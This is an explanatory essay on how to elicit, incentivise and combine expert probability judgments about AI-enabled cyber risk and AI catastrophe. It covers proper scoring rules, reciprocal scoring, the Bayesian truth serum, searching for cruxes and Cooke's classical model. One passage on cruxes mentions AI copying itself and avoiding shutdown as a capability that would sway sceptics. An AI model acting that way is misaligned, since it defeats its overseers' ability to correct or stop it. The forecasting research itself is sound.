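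Discussion brought estimates closer together within groups but not between them. On the four-hour task, Group A's estimates narrowed from 40–60% to 55–60% after discussion, while the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Someone who saw only Group A's estimates would have thought the experts nearly agreed. Discussion may have caused the groups to diverge, since a member of Group B wrote that it had changed which feature of the tasks they focused on. But the groups may also have differed from the start, since the two lowest estimates before the first discussion both came from Group B. We can't tell with so few people. Organisers who split a panel should let the groups exchange arguments before the final estimates, or reshuffle the groups between questions.

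The largest single change came on the easiest task, where one panellist went from 75% to 30%. This looks like a corrected misreading, but they gave no written reason, so they could also have been responding to an argument or to pressure.

Murray and colleagues admit that the panel was small and had little time. Some panellists also said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had pushed them to raise each estimate, which a random order would have avoided. The question didn't make clear how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, or whether the model could solve the named task every time or just once. One of the paper's five authors is also listed as a participant.

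### Nine experts and fifty questions

In December, the same research group, SaferAI, published a much larger exercise in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Nine cybersecurity experts estimated ten risk factors for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies: the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each of six stages of an attack, the ransom, and the victim's recovery costs. They estimated each factor at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 questions.

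The organisers fixed several problems from the March study. They defined "can solve" as the model solving a task more than nine times out of ten. Experts worked in their own time, used the four-part question, and met online between rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters. But they had to give four numbers for each of 50 questions, or 200 per round, plus written reasons. According to the companion paper on methods, one such attack scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

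Fatigue is an obvious worry with that workload. The organisers spread the work over a longer period partly to prevent it, and left out any factor whose probability was already at least 85% without AI. They did not report measuring fatigue, but two odd answers might be signs of it. One expert gave a value only a third of the starting figure in the evidence, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same estimate at all five capability levels for one factor, which could reflect fatigue or a considered view that AI makes no difference to that factor.

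The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks has no fixed ceiling. When the researchers combined the factors into a total annual cost, the average was above the 75th percentile of the distribution. A minority of very high values pulled it up, so a decision-maker who saw only the average would see a figure that mostly reflected the most alarming possibilities.

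The chance that a victim would pay was one of the most disputed probabilities. Some experts thought that a better model would find more damaging data and write more persuasive demands. Others replied that payment depends on company policy, and that skill at coding no longer implies skill at negotiating. Many found it hard to infer anything about extortion from a hacking test. The experts also disagreed about whether AI would bring in new attackers, since joining an established ransomware operation takes money and a reputation as well as technical skill.

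The widths of the experts' ranges were a poor guide to who was unsure. If everyone has the same evidence, an expert whose best guess is far from the others' has some reason to give a wider range. The researchers measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, and the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. The low correlations suggest that "80% confident" meant different things to different experts, which rescaling can't correct. They don't prove overconfidence, because an expert who disagrees with the rest may know something the others don't.

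Lorenz and Fritz, who later reran the exercise with AI panellists, report that a measure of disagreement among the human experts fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. About three-quarters of the disagreement therefore remained after the discussion.

Murray and colleagues call their panel a small convenience sample, made up of suitable people who were willing to help. They approached 43 experts to get nine. They also admit that some questions were too complicated, because the experts had to give one probability to cover all the times an attacker might repeat the same kind of step. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Nobody knows the right answers to the 50 questions, so neither the discussion nor the narrower spread can show that the estimates became more accurate. The team hopes to test accuracy by publishing predictions before controlled experiments that measure how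 much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks.

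## Rewarding honesty and structuring disagreement

A well-run session helps panellists work out what they believe, but it doesn't give them a reason to report it. Organisers can give them one by paying for accuracy, as long as they use a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state their true belief. The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is proper.

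Take an expert who believes that a model has a 20% chance of passing a hacking test. She could report 20%, play the danger down to 5%, or hedge at 50%:

| Report | Penalty if the model passes | Penalty if it fails | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first row's expected penalty is 0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.04. Reporting 5% would give her a slightly better score four times out of five, but the extra penalty when the model passes outweighs that gain. Any report other than 20% does worse, because the square of its difference from 20% is added to the expected penalty.

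Other sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, her expected penalty for reporting *q* would be 0.20 + 0.60*q*, and she would do best by saying 0%. A prize for the most accurate panellist also encourages misreporting. If twelve colleagues say 20% and she agrees with them, she would do better to say 15%, because she would then win outright whenever the model fails.

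*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a scoring rule that is proper for experts who care only about their average payment may not be proper for those who dislike risk. Suppose the organisers pay $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier penalty, and an expert believes the probability is 20%. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, she does best by reporting about 26%, because this narrows the gap between her possible payments. Organisers can avoid this by offering a fixed prize and raising an expert's chance of winning it as her score improves.

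### When the expert also wants a particular answer

Under the $1,000 scheme, the honest report earns an average of $840 and a report of 5% earns $817.50. Suppose the developer will release the model only if the estimate is below 10%, and that the expert gets a $500 bonus on release. She doesn't need to go as low as 5%. A report just under 10% costs her $1,000 × (0.20 − 0.10)², or $10, and brings her $500. Misreporting pays whenever

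value of the decision to the expert > accuracy pay × (belief − threshold)²

The organisers would have to raise the accuracy pay from $1,000 to more than $50,000 to outweigh the $500 bonus. Putting the expert on a panel weakens her incentive to misreport but may not remove it. If her answer has a one in twenty chance of changing the decision, the bonus is worth $25 to her on average, which is still more than the $10 in accuracy pay she would expect to lose by misreporting.

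A reputational stake may have a more gradual effect. Suppose she has told journalists that fears about AI hacking are exaggerated, and that each percentage point off her estimate is worth $3 to her. Her best report is then 5%, where lowering it by another point would cost her $3. She would understate any other belief by the same 15 points, so organisers who knew about the $3 could add them back. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that a constant distortion like this loses no information until it pushes a report to the end of the scale. Here, beliefs of 5% and 10% would both be reported as 0%.

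Decisions with a cutoff create a different problem, since experts near the cutoff have the most to gain from a small lie. Lovén and Tarkoma propose moving the cutoff. Suppose a release is worth $2.50 to an expert, and the developer wants to release only if she believes the danger is below 10%. The developer should then require a report of 5% or less. An expert who believes 10% would lose $2.50 in accuracy pay by reporting 5%, so only experts who believe less than 10% gain by doing so. The developer makes the right decision even though some reports are false. But the method works only if the stake is small compared with the accuracy pay. In this example, no cutoff is high or low enough to work if the expert's stake is more than $10.

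*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes cancelling the expert's stake in the decision instead. In its example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the ceremony is held in the park, the mayor can pay the forecaster whatever the forecaster would have gained had it been in the hall. The developer could likewise pay the expert $500 if it delays the release. However, the developer needs to know the stake quite precisely. If the release is worth $520 to the expert, the remaining $20 is still enough to make lying worthwhile. It's usually easier to ask someone who has no bonus.

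### Paying people to predict each other

Paying experts for accuracy is useless if nobody will know the answer for decades, and it can backfire if a bad outcome would make the payment worthless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a firm that asks an employee for the probability that it will go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The firm can't pay if it goes bankrupt, so the employee maximizes their expected pay by answering zero. An expert paid to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe has the same incentive.

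If tests are possible but expensive, organisers can still score a sample. For example, they could announce that they will draw two of twenty questions at random and test only those. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule remains proper when each answer has only some chance of being checked. But the average reward for accuracy on each question falls to a tenth of what it would be if all twenty were tested, so a smaller outside stake can outweigh it.

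*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests paying skilled forecasters to predict other skilled forecasters' estimates on questions that nobody can or should test. The organisers divide people with good track records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their estimate is to the other group's median.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 12% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid before 2060. If she expects the other group to study the same evidence carefully, 12% is also her best guess of its median, so she can earn the most by being honest. If she thinks the other group is complacent and will say 3%, she can earn more by writing 3%.

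The method can also reward laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who are paid only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they would be paid the same in each case. The researchers suggest including people known to work hard, since the others then have to work hard to match them.

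Private information is a more serious problem for dangerous capabilities. Reciprocal scoring rewards a forecaster who has found an obscure article for ignoring it if the other group won't know about it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss things. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that none of them does is 0.5%. But with only six people in the other group, the chance is 53%. An employee who has seen a company's confidential test results can be fairly sure that outsiders haven't, so reciprocal scoring would reward that employee for leaving out the knowledge they were invited to contribute.

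The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment that Karger and colleagues ran in June 2021. They analysed forecasts from 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes, and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a prize draw regardless of accuracy. The typical member of either scored group was more accurate than the typical control group member by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. The two scored groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, though the group scored against outcomes did slightly better when the researchers compared full ranges.

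This supports paying for accuracy in general but is weaker evidence for using reciprocal scoring on distant questions. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, whose judgement they had good reason to trust more than their own. The superforecasters were also competing on real outcomes, so they had an incentive to be accurate. On a question about 2060, each group could only try to match the other group's forecasts.

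Karger and colleagues' second study shows a weakness of rewarding forecasters for matching another team's predictions. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 and how various policies would change them. The teams ranked 13 policies and combinations of policies similarly (correlation 0.83). But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September of that year. Because the prizes depended on closeness to the other team, people who underestimated along with everyone else lost nothing by it. Seven of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards also said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

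*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argues for using reciprocal scoring on threats to humanity, and the 2022 forecasting tournament asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, compared with 7% among those who did it worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy suggests the better predictors probably understood their opponents' arguments better.

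Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone with a typical view will predict the group well without understanding anybody's arguments. Someone who estimates 32% when most of the group estimates 2% will seem bad at predicting the others' answers, whether or not 32% is right.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Scoring people on agreement discourages anyone with an unusual view from reporting it. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) tries to avoid this by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

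Imagine asking 100 security specialists whether a current AI system could break into their own employer's network. Many would be embarrassed to say yes. Suppose that 40% do, and that the average prediction was 25%:

Score for "yes" = ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47

Score for "no" = ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22

The minority answer wins. The specialists don't know these figures when they answer, but each has a reason to expect the honest answer to do well. A specialist who believes their own network is vulnerable will treat this as slight evidence that other networks are too. They might expect 35% of specialists to say "yes", and expect colleagues who feel safe to predict only 15%. They would then expect the average prediction to fall below 35%, which would make "yes" more common than predicted. A specialist who feels safe can reason the same way about "no".

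*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested whether the method could overcome a payment for lying. In one experiment, 117 students said which of 60 names, brands, films and terms they recognised, without knowing that 20 of them were invented. Students on a flat fee claimed to recognise 24% of the invented items. With a bonus of 25 cents for every item recognised, the figure rose to 55%. When the researchers kept the bonus but replaced the flat fee with payments based on the truth serum, the figure fell to 16%. The students saw what each answer had earned before moving to the next item, and a panel on AI couldn't easily provide such immediate feedback.

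Many students still claimed to know a few of the invented items. Under the truth serum without the bonus, 54% claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction" and 43% the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, about the same as with the flat fee. Both closely resemble real things, so the students probably believed they knew them. The same could happen if most experts on a panel had formed their view of AI from last year's models. They would all be answering honestly, and neither the truth serum nor reciprocal scoring could reveal that they were wrong.

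Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty on unverifiable questions and could not yet recommend any for practical use, because the evidence is sparse and most of the methods are hard to understand. He says most studies of the truth serum told participants only that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring. People become more honest when they hear this, but it is strictly true only if everyone else is honest too. In one study, 81% of people said they would vote to donate to a public good, but only 40% did so when the vote was real. Telling people that honest answers would earn the most lowered the 81% to 66%, and warning them about the bias worked equally well.

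People can also learn to exploit such methods. In a repeated game based on peer prediction, a related method, players soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid better than honest ones. A control group on fixed pay was more truthful.

The original truth serum also suits large surveys better than expert panels. In a panel of thirteen, one person's answer changes the share choosing that answer by almost 8 percentage points, and the method requires turning probabilities into categories such as "above 10%". Variants for small groups are even more complicated. Comparing actual and predicted answers may be more useful for choosing an answer than for paying people. According to MIT News, Prelec and colleagues found that picking the answer that was more popular than predicted led to 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. But their questions had known answers, such as the names of state capitals.

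### Opponents looking for cruxes

Paying experts for honest estimates doesn't reveal why they disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, experts with opposing views work together to find out why. They often look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer together.

A good crux is more than a question that both sides care about. Suppose a worried expert and a sceptic discuss the risk of an AI catastrophe, and consider whether a particular dangerous capability will appear by 2030. The worried expert gives this a 60% chance and the sceptic 10%. They say in advance how each answer would change their estimates of the risk:

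| | Now | If the capability appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

If the capability appears, both become more worried and the gap between them widens, so the gap narrows only if the capability doesn't appear. Assuming a 35% chance that it appears, halfway between their predictions, the expected gap is 12.75 points, about a third smaller than today's.

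*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes a collaboration in April and May 2023 between eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. The sceptics' initial median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned experts' was 25%. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that the arguments hadn't caused their changes. The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best cruxes that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

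The participants had made a serious effort. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert 31, and the institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. (A reader replied that the sceptics' summary had left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that humanity survives only if many things go right.) The two sides also agreed about much of the future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned experts 88%, that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would have some severe effect on humanity within the next thousand years.

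The concerned experts and the sceptics disagreed mostly about speed and about which kinds of evidence to trust. The median concerned expert thought that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics who hadn't been swayed by theory said that a demonstration of such abilities would change their views.

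The institute also found that people would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. They could be reasonably deferring to well-informed colleagues, or they could care more about belonging to a group than about the arguments. The institute had chosen participants because they disagreed strongly, and had found the concerned ones through its funder's staff and the Effective Altruism community. Less committed people might have changed their views more.

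### A pilot on faster AI research

In an August 2025 pilot, METR and the institute looked for the source of disagreement on a nearer question, whether AI that automates AI research would greatly speed up progress. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters took part.

The organisers defined a threefold speed-up using "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The speed-up would count if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Benchmarks can't compare models that far apart, so a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' economic value.

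| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold speed-up | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold speed-up, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters shrank from 12 points to 2.5 when they assumed that tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Almost all of the change was in the superforecasters' estimates. The experts may have expected AI to reach that level anyway, in which case the assumption gave them little reason to change theirs. Good scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed few minds because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027.

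This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier search for cruxes, though it looks far more successful. The earlier 5% figure allows for the chance that the crux turns out either way, while the pilot's participants assumed that the informative result had already arrived. They also only predicted how they would change their estimates, and nobody has checked whether they do.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about how likely extreme effects were, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a single year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups thought these more likely if progress sped up, but their estimates still differed even when they assumed a tenfold speed-up. Their written reasons suggest that they interpreted the speed-ups differently. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AI could match people at nearly everything,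 while the superforecasters were split on this, so some of the remaining disagreement may be due to the wording. Because the pilot had so few participants, and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, replacing one or two participants could have changed the medians considerably. A company deciding what to test can still learn from the pilot that results on month-long projects would probably persuade more people than another high score on day-long tasks.

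### Cheaper safeguards

Most organisers can't run an eight-week collaboration, but they can ask experts to write down why their estimates might be wrong. In experiments published in 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that listing reasons an answer might be wrong improved people's calibration, but listing reasons it was right did not. Experts who are asked only to "explain your estimate" will mostly give reasons it is right.

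Experimental evidence suggests that considering the opposite also reduces motivated reasoning. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) found that people with strong views on the death penalty judged mixed evidence more evenly when they asked themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way had it produced the opposite result. Telling people to be unbiased did not help. The participants were students, not experts with careers at stake, but the instruction takes only a minute and is worth including.

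Panellists can also write down in advance what would change their minds. Suppose someone puts the chance that a criminal group could break into a defended company at 20%, and thinks the next model has a 30% chance of passing a test with active defenders. If a pass would raise their estimate to 45%, a failure must lower it to about 9%, because 0.30 × 45 + 0.70 × 9.3 ≈ 20. A panellist who would raise their estimate after a pass but leave it unchanged after a failure is being inconsistent, and the facilitator can point this out before the result arrives. The written commitment also makes it harder for panellists to dismiss the test once they have seen the result.

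Researchers know more about how to find informative questions than about whether people keep such commitments. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI risk, about events that would significantly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters said how each result would change their own estimates. The researchers rated each question by how much its answer would change estimates on average, so a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. But even the best question overall, about AI causing large numbers of deaths, was only about 6% as informative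 as knowing whether AI causes extinction by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that future research could check, as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether people update as they said they would. A laboratory trial described later provides earlier evidence on how forecasters respond to a result.

There are strong reasons to separate the people who estimate from those who decide, but only indirect evidence that it helps. Weaver and Prelec found that a 25-cent bonus more than doubled false claims, so removing a similar incentive should help. The panel should give its estimate to someone who doesn't set its members' pay. Keeping the head of product off the panel isn't enough if all its members report to that person. Before seeing the estimate, the decision-makers should write down the probability at which they will act.

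An employee may give an honest estimate of 40% only if the boss can't see who gave it, but people who know that nobody will score them have less reason to think hard, as Karger and colleagues' control group showed. The organisers can provide both anonymity and accountability by giving each panellist a code and keeping the list of names themselves. Managers and colleagues then see only unnamed estimates, while the organisers can score every panellist when the questions resolve.

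## Combining the estimates and reporting them

After the final round, the organisers have an estimate from each expert, but the decision-maker usually wants a single number. Suppose four experts put the chance that a new model could carry out a certain attack at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The table shows three ways of combining these estimates and how each result changes when one expert's estimate becomes more extreme.

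| Method | Combined estimate | If 0.1% becomes 0.001% | If 30% becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.0% | 9.0% | 24.0% |
| Median | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.1% | 0.7% | 4.5% |

To take the geometric mean of odds, the organisers convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the four odds, take the fourth root and convert the result back to a probability. The product is 0.000000228, its fourth root is 0.0219, and 0.0219/1.0219 is 2.1%. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. Lowering an estimate from 0.1% to 0.001% is a large step on a logarithmic scale, so it shifts this result but hardly moves the mean. The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, which supplies 30 of the 36.1 points in the total. The median ignores how extreme the outer estimates are.

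If the developer has decided to delay the release when the combined estimate is 5% or more, the mean leads to a delay and the other two methods don't. The organisers should therefore choose the method before they see the estimates. Otherwise, someone who wants the release to go ahead can find a respectable reason to prefer the median.

### What each method assumes

The right rule for combining estimates depends on how the experts arrived at them. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which each common rule gives the correct probability, and checks them with simulations.

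The mean is correct when each expert has estimated the probability under a different scenario and one of those scenarios must hold. Suppose one expert assumes that defenders will have the same model as the attackers, and another assumes that they won't. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall probability is the mean of the two estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* favors the mean over the geometric mean of odds, and gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The mean of those estimates is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

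Tammet and colleagues consider the geometric mean of odds suitable for experts who report on the same evidence. Two perfectly calibrated experts with identical evidence would agree, so the choice of average matters only when experts interpret the evidence differently. The geometric mean suits a panel whose members overstate or understate the strength of the evidence roughly at random.

When experts have *independent* evidence, every kind of average is wrong. Suppose two specialists start from a base rate of 5%. One studies the model's test results, the other studies how companies defend themselves, and each arrives at 20%. Each has found a separate reason to raise the estimate, so the combined probability should be higher than 20%. The rule is to multiply their odds and divide by the odds of the base rate:

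Combined odds = (0.25 × 0.25) / 0.0526 = 1.19

That is a probability of 54%. If both experts had relied on the same test report, the combined probability would still be 20%. Most panels on AI fall between these two cases, because the organisers send everyone the same evidence pack but the members also know different things.

Some forecasters extremise the combined estimate, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a number above 1 to allow for experts having independent evidence. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. It can be reckless for a dangerous capability, because the experts may share the same evidence. Doubling the average log-odds of the four experts above lowers the estimate from 2.1% to 0.05%, and if all four relied on the same weak test, they have no independent evidence to justify the change.

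Evidence from practice doesn't settle which averaging method to use. In tests of AI forecasting systems, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat the plain mean. The mean's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores. But people who enter 50% when they mean "I have no idea" can distort the mean. If four panellists say 1% and a fifth does this, the mean is 10.8%, the geometric mean of odds is 2.5% and the median is 1%. The organisers should ask anyone who enters 50% whether they mean it.

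### Combining ranges

When the experts estimate a quantity, the organisers must also choose whether to average the ends of their ranges or their full probability distributions. Suppose one panellist is 90% sure that a criminal group would break into 2 to 8 of 100 companies, and another is 90% sure of 40 to 60. Averaging the ends gives a range of 21 to 34, which both panellists consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions gives a curve with two peaks and a 90% range from about 2 to 59, which is wide because the experts disagree.

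Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges is easier and still common. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies where analysts could check the answers to some of the questions. The averaged ranges failed a standard calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of those studies, which usually means the ranges were too narrow.

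### Cooke's classical model

All these methods treat the experts equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the truth will fall below the lowest number 5% of the time, between the lowest and the middle 45% of the time, between the middle and the highest another 45%, and above the highest 5%. The calibration score measures how well the actual results fit this pattern. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula for the test:

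Statistic = 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true answers that fell in bin *i*, and *pᵢ* is the expected share. An empty bin adds nothing. The table shows the formula applied to two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
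| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |
| Expert B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |

For Expert A, the sum is 2 × (3 ln 6 + 2 ln 0.444 + 3 ln 0.667 + 2 ln 4) = 10.6. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the pattern this badly or worse, which analysts read from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Half of the true answers fell outside Expert A's 90% ranges, and Expert A's score is only about 1.4%.

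The information score rewards narrow ranges. Suppose the questions ask for test scores between 0 and 100, and Expert A typically answers 40, 50 and 60. The four bins then cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the scale, and the expert has given them probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The score compares the two:

2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) + 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10) = 1.15

If Expert B typically answers 30, 50 and 70, the same calculation gives 0.55. An expert who spread the probability evenly over the whole scale would score zero.

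Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, which is 0.016 for Expert A and 0.38 for Expert B. Expert B therefore gets 96% of the weight and Expert A gets 4%, although Expert A was twice as informative. Cooke designed the calibration score to dominate so that experts can't make up for poor calibration by sounding precise. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel its best score on the seeds. The cut-off helps ensure that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight by giving the percentiles they actually believe.

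With ten questions, one answer can change the weights a lot. If one of the three answers below Expert A's ranges had fallen just inside its range, the calibration score would have risen from 0.014 to 0.10 and the expert's weight from 4% to 24%. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give an example of two experts with identical 90% ranges on ten questions. Only four of their middle estimates differ, yet one expert scores 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions, and the other 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences and add that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions.

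### Does weighting by performance help?

Scoring the weighted panel on the same seeds that set the weights would overstate its performance. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's seeds and scored the panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, later extended the count to 42 of 49 studies.

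Performance weighting raised the combined score because it gave narrower, more informative ranges, which more than made up for slightly worse calibration. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. An organiser who mainly fears missing a dangerous capability may reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

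Results also varied a lot between studies. At the 80% split, performance weights scored 7.5 times as high as equal weights in a study of errors by flight crews, but less than half as high in a study of surgical procedures. Cooke and colleagues found that the quality of a panel's best expert did most to explain where weighting helped.

Other researchers have doubted the method. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, used the others to set the weights, and then predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

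Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one seed is biased against performance weights, and they illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the expert who expects heads, who now gets four times the weight of the other. The combined forecast for the missing toss is then 68% heads, although that toss was tails. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error, so performance weighting looks bad whichever toss the analyst leaves out.

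This is a good reply to Clemen's test, but it doesn't remove the problem of small seed sets. In a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the seeds to set the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one case, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to all of the panel's weight, depending on which seeds were used. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests validate the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

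They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They randomly reassigned each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times and compared these scrambled panels with the real one. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of the scrambled scores in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. Some experts are therefore better calibrated than others, at least on questions like the seeds.

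*Probability forecasts and their combination* (Winkler, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) lists dependence among forecasters and the choice of evaluation measure among the remaining challenges. The choice of measure matters here because Colson and Cooke judged the weighted panels by the same kind of score that set the weights. But they cite an earlier analysis that used a different measure and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of held-out predictions. Cooke has an interest in his own method, but he has published the data, so others can check the results.

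### Seed questions for AI capabilities

Seed questions are useful only if doing well on them is evidence that an expert will do well on the real question. Hanea and Nane sort seeds by subject and by whether anyone knows the answer yet. The table gives possible seeds for the question about criminals breaking into defended companies.

| | Nobody knows the answer yet | The organisers know but the panel doesn't |
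|---|---|---|
| **Same subject** | How far a forthcoming model will get through a simulated company network | Unpublished results of an existing model on that network |
| **Neighbouring subject** | The result of a pending trial of AI help with software repair | Unpublished scores on a programming benchmark |

Hanea and Nane most prefer forthcoming results in the same subject, and treat known results in a neighbouring subject as a last resort. Unpublished results are easier to collect, but the organisers have to make sure that no panellist has seen them, because an employee of the developer may know half of the answers.

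Seeds should have the same format as the real question. The classical model works best with quantities, such as the number of companies out of 100. Its version for yes-or-no events needs many more seeds, and Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two kinds of question. Experts should also give the percentiles directly, because if the organisers rescale ranges that experts gave at their own chosen confidence, the seeds will partly test the rescaling.

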